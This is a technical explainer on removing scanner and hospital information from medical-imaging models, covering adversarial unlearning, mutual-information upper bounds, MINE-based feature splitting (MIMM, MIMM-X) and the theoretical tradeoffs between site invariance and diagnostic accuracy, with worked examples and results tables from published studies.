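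Each batch then needs three updates. The first adjusts the feature extractor and the prediction layers to do the medical task. The second holds the features fixed and adjusts the site classifier to identify the scanner. The third holds the site classifier fixed and adjusts the feature extractor to lower the confusion loss. Dinsdale and colleagues start with a period of training without the third update, because a site classifier that had not learned to recognise the scanners would score at chance whatever the features contained. The extra updates raised the time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds but did not slow down the finished model.

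### Why a low lower bound sets no limit

The lower bound equals the true mutual information minus the KL term, which measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Adversarial training can therefore lower the bound either by removing site information or by keeping it in a form that this classifier cannot detect.

Suppose two of the features are each +1 or −1. They have the same sign in every scan from A and opposite signs in every scan from B, and the sign of the first feature is random. Neither feature alone carries any information about the hospital. A site classifier that computes a weighted sum of the two can do no better than give each hospital a probability of 50%, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the lower bound is zero. But the product of the two features identifies the hospital every time, so the true mutual information is 1 bit.

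Whether this matters depends on the layer that uses the features. A diagnosis layer that also computes only a weighted sum could not use the product of the two features either. Ganin and colleagues therefore require the site classifier to be able to represent every rule that the diagnosis layer can. Even then, the protection depends on training the site classifier as well as possible, and it doesn't extend to a more complex model later built on the same features.

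Moyer and colleagues reported an example of this failure in 2018, using 45,222 US census records to predict people's finances while hiding their sex. They tested an earlier method based on adversarial training. The adversary used in training predicted sex poorly, but a new one trained afterwards on the frozen features was correct in 88.8% of cases, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the majority. They could not reproduce the much better figures published by the method's inventors, and allowed that they might have unintentionally built a stronger adversary. Their own method, which uses an upper bound, reduced the figure to 77.6% with no loss of accuracy on the main task, though this was still ten points above guessing.

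A benchmark by Müller and Berens gives similar evidence on images. They used gradient reversal to hide the line thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays and an artificial noise pattern in eye scans. A probe that classified each image by its 30 nearest neighbours still recovered the hidden variable with accuracies of 59%, 69% and 76%, compared with 80%, 85% and 84% after ordinary training and 50% by chance. Gradient reversal removed only part of the information, and only a small part in the eye scans. None of these variables is a hospital, but developers use the same procedure to hide site.

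### The upper bound: compress, and tell the decoder the site

An upper bound avoids this problem, because pushing it down does limit the true value. The derivation in Moyer's 2018 paper starts from an identity that involves the image X as well as the features and the site:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) + I(Z;S|X).

The last term is zero. The network computes the features from the image alone, so for someone who already has the image, the features add nothing about the site. The middle term can be written as H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). This gives

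I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) + H(X|Z,S) − H(X|S).

H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the image that remains for someone who knows both its features and its site, and nobody can calculate it for real scans. Moyer's group therefore adds a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the image from the features and a site label. The decoder's cross-entropy, or reconstruction error, cannot be lower than H(X|Z,S), for the same reason that a site classifier's cross-entropy cannot be lower than H(S|Z). In the adversarial derivation, the cross-entropy has a minus sign and yields a lower bound. Here it has a plus sign, so it yields an upper bound:

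I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) + reconstruction error − H(X|S).

I(Z;X) is how much information the features keep about the image, and reducing it means compressing the image more. H(X|S) is how much images vary within a site, which is a property of the dataset that training can't change.

A toy case shows why the sum limits site information in particular. Suppose an image consists of four random bits, one recording the hospital and three recording anatomy unrelated to the hospital. H(X|S) is then 3 bits.

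| What the features keep | I(Z;X) | Reconstruction error | H(X\|S) | Upper bound on I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and anatomy | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Anatomy only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hospital only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Keeping a bit of anatomy adds 1 to the compression term and reduces the reconstruction error by 1, so the bound does not change. Keeping the hospital bit also adds 1 to the compression term, but it does not reduce the reconstruction error, because the decoder already has the hospital's label. The hospital bit therefore raises the bound by 1. Since the penalty is the same whether or not the model keeps the anatomy, the main task determines whether it does.

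According to the appendix to Moyer's 2020 study, the bound equals the true value only if the decoder models the images correctly. A decoder whose error is 2 bits higher than necessary makes the bound 2 bits too high, even though the true value is at most 1 bit with two hospitals. H(X|S) is also unknown for real scans, so training can lower the bound, but nobody can calculate from it how many bits of information about the site remain.

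For each scan, the encoder (the feature extractor in this design) produces a bell-shaped distribution for each feature instead of a fixed number. Training draws a random value from each distribution, and wider distributions carry less information. The compression term is the average KL divergence between each scan's distribution and the distribution over all scans together. That overall distribution is hard to compute, so the 2018 paper compares the scans in a batch in pairs, for which a simple formula exists.

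The complete loss for reconstructing images is then

KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] + λ KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)] + (1 + λ) × reconstruction error,

where q(z|x) is the distribution for one scan, q(z) is the distribution over all scans and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped reference. The first term comes from the variational autoencoder, a standard network for compressing and reconstructing data, and it compresses the features even when λ is zero. For diagnosis, the 2018 paper adds a third network that predicts the label from the features. Only training needs the site labels. The finished model can make a prediction without knowing where a scan came from.

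### Diffusion MRI: the same people on every scanner

In 2020, Moyer and colleagues applied the upper bound to diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue and so shows the direction of nerve fibres. Their aim was harmonisation, which means taking a scan from one machine and predicting what another would have recorded. The encoder compresses the scan into features that should not depend on the scanner, and the decoder reconstructs it with the label of a different scanner. The decoder receives only these features and the new label, so I(Z;S) also limits how much information the harmonised image can contain about the original scanner.

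The data came from 15 people, nine for training, one for validation and five for testing. Each person was scanned on both a Prisma and a Connectom scanner, with two protocols on each, one measuring water movement in 30 directions and the other in 60. The team treated the four combinations of scanner and protocol as four sites. Since the same people appeared at every site, the differences between sites were purely technical, whereas most pooled datasets also have differences in patients.

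The network worked on small patches, each containing one point in the brain and its six neighbours, and reduced the 637 numbers in a patch to 32 features. It trained without matching patches from the same person on two scanners, which were used only to check the results. The team mapped scans in both directions between the 30-direction Prisma protocol and each of the other three sites. In all six tasks, the error was lower than that of an earlier method by Mirzaalian and others, but the advantage was smaller when the protocols differed more.

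To measure how much site information remained, the researchers trained new classifiers on the frozen features. They repeated this for networks trained without the site penalty (λ = 0), and for networks trained without either the penalty or the autoencoder's own compression term. The table shows how often the classifiers predicted the correct site for a patch.

| Sites in training | Chance | Full method | No site penalty | No penalty and no compression term |
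|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 30 | 50% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| Prisma 30 and Prisma 60 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Prisma 30 and Connectom 60 | 50% | 63% | 68% | 85% |
| All four | 25% | 41% | 41% | 62% |

The site penalty accounts for at most five percentage points of the reduction here. Most of the reduction came from general compression and a decoder that had the site label, and Moyer and colleagues note that an acceptable method is possible with λ at zero. The site also remained detectable in three of the four cases. These figures are for single patches, and a whole scan has thousands, so a classifier that combined them could probably do much better than 61%.

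Moyer, Ver Steeg and Thompson (2020), in *Overview of Scanner Invariant Representations*, describe the new classifier as a lower-bound proxy for the remaining site information. So training reduced an upper bound, but the check gives a lower bound, which has the weakness described above.

The method also overestimated low values of mean kurtosis, a common measure, with average errors above 300% in several tasks. It worked patch by patch, so it could not correct scanner effects that extend across the brain, and the team tested it only on white matter.

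### Brain age: unlearning the scanner

Dinsdale and colleagues tested their three-step method mainly on predicting a person's age from a brain MRI. They combined three collections of scans, each from a different model of scanner: UK Biobank (5,508 for training), OASIS (813) and Whitehall II (452). The table gives the average error in years and a classifier's accuracy at identifying the scanner from the features.

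| Training on all three datasets | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner accuracy (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weight for each dataset | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weight and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Most of the improvement on OASIS and Whitehall II came from averaging the prediction error within each dataset (middle row), which Dinsdale's method does so that UK Biobank doesn't dominate because of its size. Unlearning the scanner then changed the errors by less than 0.2 years. Its clear effect in this experiment was to reduce the accuracy of scanner prediction to chance without making the age predictions worse.

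The fall to 34% may slightly overstate how much scanner information unlearning removed. After ordinary training, the team trained a new scanner classifier on the frozen features. After unlearning, they instead kept training the original adversary until it stopped improving. In Moyer's 2018 experiments, a new adversary could succeed where the original one failed.

Unlearning helped more in one test on a dataset that the network had never seen. A network trained on OASIS and Whitehall II had an average error of 5.71 years on UK Biobank with ordinary training, 4.56 with equal weights, and 3.38 with both equal weights and unlearning. Unlearning gave almost no benefit in the other two pairings. Compared with equal weights alone, it reduced the error on OASIS from 4.19 to 4.07 years and left the error on Whitehall II at about 4.6.

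The team also tested the method on ABIDE, an autism research collection, using scans from 16 scanners with between 27 and 165 training scans each. Accuracy at identifying the scanner fell from 55.9% to 6.42%, where chance was 6.25%. Errors in predicting age fell at every site except one, whose participants were much older than the rest.

In the experiment closest to hospitals A and B, Dinsdale and colleagues trained on subsets of UK Biobank and OASIS whose ages overlapped by only five years, so a person's age could largely be inferred from the scanner. They tested on the full range of ages. Ordinary training produced average errors of 16.5 years on UK Biobank and 15.5 on OASIS. Unlearning the scanner on all the scans reduced these to 6.11 and 4.44, and unlearning it only on people in the overlapping age range reduced them to 5.49 and 4.37. They suggest a similar approach for disease, using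 only the healthy volunteers to unlearn the scanner if one scanner handled most of the patients. With no overlap, they expect unlearning to remove information about the main task too.

A final test, on dividing brain scans into tissue types (segmentation), shows that the position of the site classifier matters. The team used a U-Net, a network in which some connections skip past the most compressed layer. When they attached the site classifier only to that layer, a probe on the last layer still identified the scanner 100% of the time, because site information could bypass the penalised features or reappear in later layers. When they attached the classifier to the last layer, accuracy fell to 51%, where chance was 50%, and the segmentations were as good as before.

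### What later work took from these studies

*ImUnity* (Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues, 2021) uses Dinsdale's confusion loss to harmonise images, which was also the aim of Moyer's study. Harmonised images can serve many clinical questions, whereas a network trained for one task has to be retrained for each new question. ImUnity attaches the site classifier to the compressed features of an image generator that has no skip connections, so site information cannot bypass the penalty. An optional module rewards features that still predict chosen facts about the patient, such as autism status. Cackowski and colleagues trained the network on ABIDE and tested it on people scanned on several machines in two other collections. They report that the harmonised images were closer to the real ones than those from competing methods, and that harmonisation made autism easier to detect.

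### Choosing λ

None of these studies has a principled way to set the strength of the penalty. Moyer and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for diffusion MRI, after loosely adjusting the weights until the parts of the loss were similar in size. Cackowski and colleagues found ImUnity's five weights, which range from 0.001 to 100, by trial and error. Dinsdale and colleagues report that their results changed little with the weights. A value from one method can't be reused in another, because an adversary's cross-entropy and a KL divergence over 32 features have different scales. A penalty with λ = 0.01 in one method may be stronger than one with λ = 1 in the other.

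Researchers usually choose λ by training several versions of a model and comparing them on validation data, which are scans held back from training. If these scans come from the same pool as the training scans, the shortcut works on them too, and the comparison favours too small a λ. For hospitals A and B, it favours a λ below 0.43, where the model keeps information about the hospital and has a prediction error of 0.364 bits, compared with 0.722 for a model that uses only the sign of disease. On the inverted test set, the first model would be right for 10% of patients and the second for 80%.

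Comparing the full loss, including the penalty, would be no better. The penalty can only increase the loss, so λ = 0 always gives the lowest value.

Müller and Berens trained and validated on data in which 95% of the images followed the link between confounder and label, and they kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. This may have favoured versions that still used the confounder, so their benchmark could understate how well gradient reversal can work. Their chest X-ray results also show that an ordinary test set can miss much of the benefit. Gradient reversal raised the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs from 0.79 to 0.83 on the original test set, but from 0.46 to 0.64 on the inverted one.

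A better validation set breaks the link between site and diagnosis. Developers can do this by giving more weight to the unusual patients, in this case the healthy ones from A and the ill ones from B, until ill patients carry half the weight at each hospital. The model that uses the hospital then scores 50%, and the model that uses only the sign still scores 80%, so the comparison favours a larger λ. However, a validation set with a tenth of the 2,000 scans would have only about ten unusual patients from each hospital, and a handful of errors among them could change which λ looks best. The method doesn't work for datasets like the early COVID-19 collections, where the source fully determines the diagnosis, because they have no unusual patients.

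## How does separating disease features from site features work?

Gradient reversal and unlearning try to remove site information from a single set of features. An alternative is for the encoder to split its features into two parts. The disease part feeds a layer that predicts the diagnosis, and the site part feeds a layer that predicts the site. A penalty discourages dependence between the two parts. The finished model needs only the disease part to make a diagnosis.

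Müller and Berens write the loss for this design in a general form:

loss = ½ (diagnosis error + site error) + λ × D(Z_d, Z_s),

where Z_d is the disease part, Z_s is the site part and D is any measure of dependence between them. In the version discussed here, D is the mutual information I(Z_d;Z_s). The site error has a plus sign, whereas in adversarial training it has a minus sign. Training therefore makes the encoder as good as possible at recognising the hospital, and only the penalty keeps that information out of the disease part.

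### What the penalty covers

The split design penalises I(Z_d;Z_s), the information shared by the disease part and the site part. It does not directly penalise I(Z_d;S), the information that the disease part gives about the site itself, and the two can differ a lot. The table below uses hospitals A and B again, where the real sign of disease is right for 80% of patients, and gives figures in bits.

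| Disease part contains | Site part contains | Penalised: I(Z_d;Z_s) | Site information in the disease part: I(Z_d;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Hospital | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Sign and hospital | Hospital | 1 | 1 |
| Sign and hospital | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Sign | Sign and hospital | 1 | 0.173 |

In the first two rows, the site part holds only the hospital's identity, so the penalty equals the site information. In the third row, the site part is empty. Nothing can depend on an empty list, so the penalty is zero even though the disease part identifies the hospital every time. In the last row, the site part also contains the sign of disease, so the disease part is penalized for containing that sign, even though it should contain it.

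A short derivation gives the general condition:

I(Z_d;S) ≤ I(Z_d;Z_s,S) = I(Z_d;Z_s) + I(Z_d;S|Z_s) ≤ I(Z_d;Z_s) + H(S|Z_s).

The first step holds because the disease part shares at least as much information with the site and the site part together as with the site alone. The equality splits that joint information into two terms. The last step holds because the disease part cannot remove more uncertainty about the site than remains once the site part is known.

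So the site information in the disease part is at most the penalised quantity plus H(S|Z_s). If the site part always identifies the site, H(S|Z_s) is zero, and a penalty of zero means the disease part contains no site information. If the site can be predicted correctly from the site part for only 90% of scans from two equally common hospitals, up to 0.469 bits of site information can remain in the disease part even when the penalty is zero. The method therefore needs the layer that predicts the site.

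Developers can check H(S|Z_s) by measuring the cross-entropy of the site prediction on new scans, which is never below it. The other term is harder to measure because the disease and site parts are both lists of continuous numbers. Developers usually estimate it with MINE, a neural estimator.

### MINE: a network that estimates mutual information

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, start from the fact that mutual information is the KL divergence between P, the joint distribution of two variables, and Q, the distribution that they would have if they kept their individual frequencies but were independent. A theorem by Donsker and Varadhan rewrites any KL divergence as a maximisation problem. In bits, it reads

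KL(P‖Q) = max over T of { E_P[T] − log₂ E_Q[2^T] },

where T is any function that assigns a number to each pair of values, E_P is the average over pairs from P and E_Q is the average over pairs from Q. (Strictly, the maximum is a limit that T may only approach.) The original uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

MINE replaces "any function" with a neural network, which Belghazi and colleagues call the statistics network and others call the critic. The critic takes a disease part and a site part and returns a score. Training raises its scores for real pairs and lowers them for pairs whose parts are drawn independently.

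The two parts of any one scan form a real pair. To get independent pairs, MINE shuffles the batch, so it might combine the disease part of scan 1 with the site part of scan 7. Shuffling breaks the link between the parts but doesn't change either part's own distribution, since each part still comes from a real scan.

Suppose that both parts reveal the hospital perfectly, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. In every real pair, the two parts point to the same hospital. After shuffling, they point to the same hospital only half the time. The estimate then depends on the critic's scores:

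- If the critic gives every pair the same score, the two terms cancel and the estimate is 0.
- If it gives +1 to pairs that match and −1 to pairs that don't, the estimate is 1 − log₂ 1.25 = 0.68 bits.
- If it gives +3 and −3, the estimate is 0.98 bits.

More extreme scores bring the estimate closer to 1, but no critic can exceed the true value when the averages cover the whole distribution.

Training alternates between the two networks:

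1. The encoder processes one batch. With the critic held fixed, the encoder and the prediction layers change to reduce the two prediction errors plus λ times the critic's estimate.
2. With the encoder held fixed, the critic trains on several further batches of real and shuffled pairs to raise its estimate.

The critic gets more batches because its estimate has to keep up with features that change at every step. If it falls behind, the estimate is too low and the penalty has little effect. The extra batches slow training. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) note this drawback in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, where they compare MINE with faster alternatives. In one of their experiments, the encoder trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and the extra critic updates multiplied the number of passes by the length of the cycle.

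Small batches also bias the gradient, because the second term is the logarithm of an average and a batch average replaces the full one. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over earlier batches. On artificial data with known mutual information, their estimator was much more accurate than an older nearest-neighbour method for variables with 20 dimensions. They also proved that the estimate can come as close as desired to the true value, given a large enough critic and enough samples. The number of samples they prove sufficient grows a little faster than the number of parameters in the critic and roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved, so the proof offers little reassurance for a pool of a few thousand scans.

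Like the site classifier in adversarial training, MINE gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so a low estimate doesn't show that the two parts are independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) describes *CLUB* (2020), an upper bound, as a more principled choice for minimisation. *CLUB* also penalises the information shared between a content part and a domain part, where "domain" means the data source.

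### From fetal ultrasound to MIMM

Before researchers applied the split design to hospital data, *Domain Agnostic Learning with Disentangled Representations* (2019) minimised the mutual information between domain-specific features and features common to all domains. Meng, Matthew and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to fetal ultrasound in *Mutual Information-based Disentangled Neural Networks for Classifying Unseen Categories in Different Domains*. Their method, MIDNet, has one encoder for the anatomy and another for the domain, and uses MINE to estimate the information they share. A decoder has to reconstruct each image from both parts, which discourages the domain part from being empty or filled with noise.

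One experiment treated each ultrasound machine as a separate domain. It used about 6,000 images from a GE machine and 5,000 from a Philips machine, showing four standard views (the abdomen, brain, femur and lips). MIDNet was trained on all four views from the GE machine but only the abdomen and brain from the Philips machine, then tested on Philips images of the femur and lips. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than that of any competing method.

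A similar experiment used images with and without acoustic shadows as the two domains. MIDNet also did better than versions of itself with one component removed. Removing the mutual-information penalty hurt performance less than removing the step that pulls together the features of the same view from both domains. The F1 score on the unseen combinations was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.60 without that step.

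MIDNet still trains two networks with opposing objectives, although Meng and colleagues present it as a non-adversarial method that avoids the instability of adversarial training. MINE's critic is trained to raise the same mutual-information estimate that the encoder is trained to lower. The critic compares two sets of features, whereas an adversary compares features with a label.

Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) developed the design into a general remedy for shortcuts in medical images, the Mutual Information Minimization Model (MIMM). It has a single encoder whose output splits into two halves, one for the main task and one for a suspected confounder, and it uses MINE's estimate of the mutual information between them as the penalty. They checked the basic idea on two non-medical benchmarks, Morpho-MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and also tested the model on three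 medical databases: the German National Cohort (NAKO), UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. They report that MIMM made predictions more accurate and reliable.

A conference abstract by Fay, Yang and colleagues, *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*, describes a study of 8,326 brain MRI scans from two of these databases, UK Biobank and NAKO. In the first task, the network predicted a person's sex, and the confounder was the cohort. The team chose the training scans so that 90% of the women came from UK Biobank and 90% of the men from NAKO. The encoder trained on one batch, then the critic trained on two.

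On a test set with the proportions reversed, accuracy fell 15% for a network without the penalty and less than 0.1% for MIMM. The half of the features meant for predicting sex still identified the cohort in about 63% of cases without the penalty and 54% with it, compared with 50% by chance. The pattern was the same in a second task, predicting whether a person was younger or older with sex as the confounder.

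Both cohorts in the first task used the same scanner model, a 3-tesla Siemens Skyra, although the abstract describes the confounder as the scanner. The cohorts may have differed in settings, image processing or participants, so the result is evidence about cohort effects more than about a change of scanner make.

### Several confounders at once

MIMM handles one confounder, but pooled scans usually have several. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends it to N confounders by dividing the features into N + 1 equal-sized parts, one for the main task and one for each confounder. A single critic then estimates the mutual information between the main part and all the confounder parts joined into one list.

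A single critic takes less compute than one per confounder and can detect more dependence. The main part shares at least as much information with the whole list of confounder parts as with any one of them. The information shared with the whole list also includes dependence that appears only in combination. For example, the main part may reveal whether sex and cohort match without revealing either one. The penalty does not apply between the confounder parts, so the features for sex and cohort may still overlap.

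More tasks in one loss create a problem of balance. Recognising the cohort is much easier than judging age from a brain scan, so the easy tasks can dominate training. MIMM-X addresses this with dynamic loss scaling, which multiplies the error of each task by

γ_i = (L_i / L̄)^α_i,

where L_i is that task's current error, L̄ is the average error over all the tasks and α_i controls how strongly the weight reacts. Suppose the errors are 0.6 for age, 0.2 for sex and 0.1 for cohort, so the average is 0.3. With the exponents from the brain experiment, 0.3 for the main task and 0.8 for the confounders, the weights are 1.23 for age, 0.72 for sex and 0.42 for cohort. Tasks that the network has already learned thus have less influence on the next update.

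The exponent for the main task also rises during training, to put more emphasis on that task towards the end. It rose from 0.3 to 0.31 in the brain experiment and from 0.3 to 0.4 in the first chest X-ray experiment.

MIMM-X also adds attention weights over the confounders, to emphasise those that matter most. It learns one number per confounder, converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each confounder part by its weight before the layer that predicts the confounders. A linear layer can undo a constant multiplication, so the weights probably affect how quickly the network learns each confounder more than what it can represent.

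### The brain MRI experiment

In the main test of MIMM-X, the model predicts whether a person is young (under 51) or old (over 57) from one horizontal slice through the middle of a brain scan. The confounders are sex and dataset (NAKO or UK Biobank). Fay and colleagues linked both to age in the training data by drawing 90% of each age group from one sex and one dataset. Age group is therefore linked to dataset with the same 90/10 split as disease is to hospital in the example of A and B.

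The model was trained on 2,896 images and tested on three sets. The validation set (244 images) had the same links as the training data, the inverted set (538) reversed them, and the balanced set (1,760) had none. The encoder was a small network with four convolutional layers, λ was 1.5, and the critic trained on five batches for each batch used to train the encoder.

The comparison included four other methods. Ordinary training used the same split network without the penalty. Rebalancing resampled the rarer combinations of age, sex and dataset until the links between them disappeared. Distance correlation replaced mutual information with a measure of dependence that a formula calculates directly from a batch, so it needs no critic. For MIMM, the team trained one model against sex and another against dataset and averaged their results. The table gives age prediction accuracy in percent.

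| Method | Validation | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | **87.3** |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 | 41.7 | 73.4 |
| MIMM | 74.4 | 45.7 | 58.9 |
| MIMM-X | 84.2 | **82.8** | 82.6 |

With ordinary training, the score fell from 96.3% to 27.2% when the links reversed, as expected. MIMM-X scored almost the same on all three sets. Its disease part (here, the part for age) contained almost no information about the confounders. It predicted sex correctly in 51.8% of cases and dataset in 50%, compared with about 70% for both after ordinary training.

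Fay and colleagues conclude that MIMM-X generalises best, because it had the smallest drop and the highest accuracy on the inverted set. The figures can also be read in favour of rebalancing. MIMM-X led rebalancing by 0.9 points on the inverted set, about five images out of 538, and the paper gives no error bars. Rebalancing led by 4.7 points on the balanced set, about 83 images out of 1,760. A small drop is also not enough to recommend a model, since a model that always guesses would have no drop.

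They also argue that rebalancing takes more computation, because resampling enlarged the training set by 224.3%. But MIMM-X needs additional batches for its critic, and comparing the sizes of the training sets doesn't account for that computation.

The team also removed the two added components to see what each contributed. The last two columns show how well the confounder parts predicted their own confounders on the balanced set.

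| Version | Age, validation | Age, inverted | Age, balanced | Sex, balanced | Dataset, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, neither component | 46.3 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 95.8 |
| Penalty and attention weights | 94.2 | 33.2 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 57.3 |
| Penalty and loss scaling | 85.6 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Penalty and both components | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| Both components, no penalty | 89.6 | 42.9 | 66.6 | 90.5 | 99.8 |

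Without either component, age prediction was near chance. The network had learned to identify the dataset, and it satisfied the penalty by leaving almost no useful information in the age part.

With only the attention weights, by contrast, the confounder parts became poor at predicting sex and dataset, while the age part clearly used the shortcut, scoring 94.2% on the validation set and 33.2% on the inverted one. This fits the third row of the table for hospitals A and B, where an empty site part makes the penalty zero whatever the disease part contains.

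Loss scaling made the largest difference among the added components, probably because it kept both sides of the network learning. The penalty was also necessary. With both components but no penalty, accuracy on the inverted set was 42.9% (last row), compared with 82.8% for the full method. A developer who adds only the penalty to an existing network may therefore get a model no better than guessing, and the cause could be the balance between the tasks rather than the data.

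### The chest X-ray experiments

The other two experiments used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the first, Fay and colleagues linked effusion to both sex and age in 4,126 training images. In the second, they linked it only to sex, in 9,850 images. They also named age and the presence of any of 12 other lung conditions as confounders in the second experiment, but kept their natural distributions to better match real clinical data. The table gives the percentage accuracy for effusion.

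| Method | Sex and age linked: validation | Inverted | Balanced | Only sex linked: validation | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 85.4 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| Rebalancing | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Distance correlation | 87.8 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 54.9 | 70.9 |
| MIMM | 87.2 | 51.0 | 71.4 | – | – | – |
| MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

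MIMM-X and rebalancing performed about equally on the inverted and balanced sets, and both did far better than ordinary training when the links reversed. MIMM-X was more accurate on the validation sets, but the shortcut still works there, so part of that advantage may come from using it. Between the validation and inverted sets, the accuracy of MIMM-X fell by about 16 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, compared with 7.4 and 4.8 points for rebalancing. Fay and colleagues treat the absence of a drop as the sign that a model has avoided the shortcut, and by that standard neither method fully succeeded on X-rays.

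In the second experiment, the confounder parts identified the other lung conditions in only 58.1% of cases on the balanced set, not far above chance. By the inequality above, a zero penalty would then guarantee very little about this confounder. In a separate check, the effusion part identified these conditions in only 50.9% of cases, so little of that information seems to have leaked into it. But the figure was only 60.3% even with ordinary training, so there was not much to remove.

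### What the method needs, and what the tests leave out

Developers have to name the confounders in advance and, as Müller and colleagues point out, need labels for them to train the separate parts. If nobody has recorded which X-rays came from portable machines, no part of the features is set aside for that difference. MIMM-X may still remove some of it when it coincides with a recorded confounder such as the hospital. Fay and colleagues leave automatically discovering unknown confounders, and handling more than three confounders, to future work.

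Five of the seven links between a confounder and the main label in these experiments were artificial, and every confounder had only two values. Dataset was the only confounder that resembled site, and the test scans came from the same two cohorts as the training scans. A pooled dataset such as the Parkinson's collection of Souza and colleagues, with 41 centres and natural differences in disease rates, is a much harder case.

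When site and disease are correlated, the disease features and site features cannot both be fully accurate and fully independent of each other. The stronger the correlation, the more it limits what training can achieve. Funke and colleagues therefore penalise the dependence that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. MINE was nevertheless among the strongest methods in the later benchmark by Müller and Berens.

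## When does removing site information also remove the disease signal?

A marginal site penalty, which pushes I(Z;S) towards zero across all patients together, removes part of the disease signal when the disease is more common at some sites than at others. A conditional penalty pushes I(Z;S|Y) towards zero, so it compares only patients with the same diagnosis and can keep features that the marginal penalty removes.

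### The cost of full independence

Suppose a marginal penalty has worked perfectly on scans from hospitals A and B, where 90% and 10% of the patients are ill. The features Z then hold no information about the hospital S, and the information they can hold about the diagnosis Y has a ceiling:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y|S) ≤ H(Y|S) = 0.469 bits.

The reasoning is the same as for the split-feature bound in the previous section, and I(Z;S) drops out because it is zero by assumption. Z loses at least 0.531 bits of the 1 bit in the diagnosis, which is exactly the mutual information between diagnosis and hospital.

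The real ceiling is lower still. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, proved that features independent of the site can hold at most

H(Y) − Δ × H(S)

bits about the diagnosis, where Δ is the difference between the two sites' disease rates. For A and B this is 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 bits. Their theorem assumes that a scan settles both the diagnosis and the hospital, so the whole loss comes from the demand for independence. The best possible features take only three values:

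| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 ill | 100 healthy | 800 ill |
| Hospital B | 100 ill | 100 healthy | 800 healthy |

Each value is equally common at both hospitals, so a patient's value doesn't indicate their hospital. Values 1 and 2 are enough to diagnose 400 of the 2,000 patients. Value 3 covers the other 1,600, half of them ill, and doesn't help separate the ill from the healthy. A network still has to distinguish the hospitals to compute these features, because it must give most of A's ill patients and most of B's healthy patients the same value.

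At the other extreme, Zhao and colleagues show that features that fully determine the diagnosis must contain at least I(S;Y) bits of information about the site, which is 0.531 here. A network can reach points between these extremes by randomly choosing between two sets of features for each scan.

### A floor under the error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, express the cost in wrong diagnoses. If the features are independent of the site, so is any prediction made from them, and the model calls the same share q of patients ill at both hospitals. At A, 90% of patients really are ill. If the model calls only 70% of them ill, it must miss at least 20% of A's patients. In general, the error rate at A is at least |0.9 − q| and the error rate at B is at least |q − 0.1|. Whatever q is, these add up to at least the distance between 0.9 and 0.1:

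error at A + error at B ≥ 0.8.

At least one hospital therefore has an error rate of 40% or more. Since the two hospitals are the same size, no model built on these features can be right for more than 60% of the pooled patients. A model that used only the real sign of disease would be right for 80%. But that sign appears in 74% of A's scans and 26% of B's, so a strong marginal penalty discourages the model from using it.

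The floor equals the difference in disease rates. It is 0.33 for the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. For the early COVID-19 collections it is 1, which a model can reach without looking at the scan. The floor does not depend on the size of the hospitals. In a pool dominated by one large hospital, overall accuracy can look good while a small hospital has most of the errors.

When a penalty removes only some of the site information, the minimum sum of the two sites' error rates is lower. Zhao and Gordon show that this minimum drops by the difference between the sites' rates of positive predictions. For the model that uses only the sign, that difference is 0.48, so its two error rates must add up to at least 0.32, and they add up to 0.4.

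Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with an adversary to hide the person's sex. In the test data, the two error rates and the difference in positive predictions changed with the adversary's weight as follows.

| Adversary's weight | Difference in positive predictions | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|
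| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

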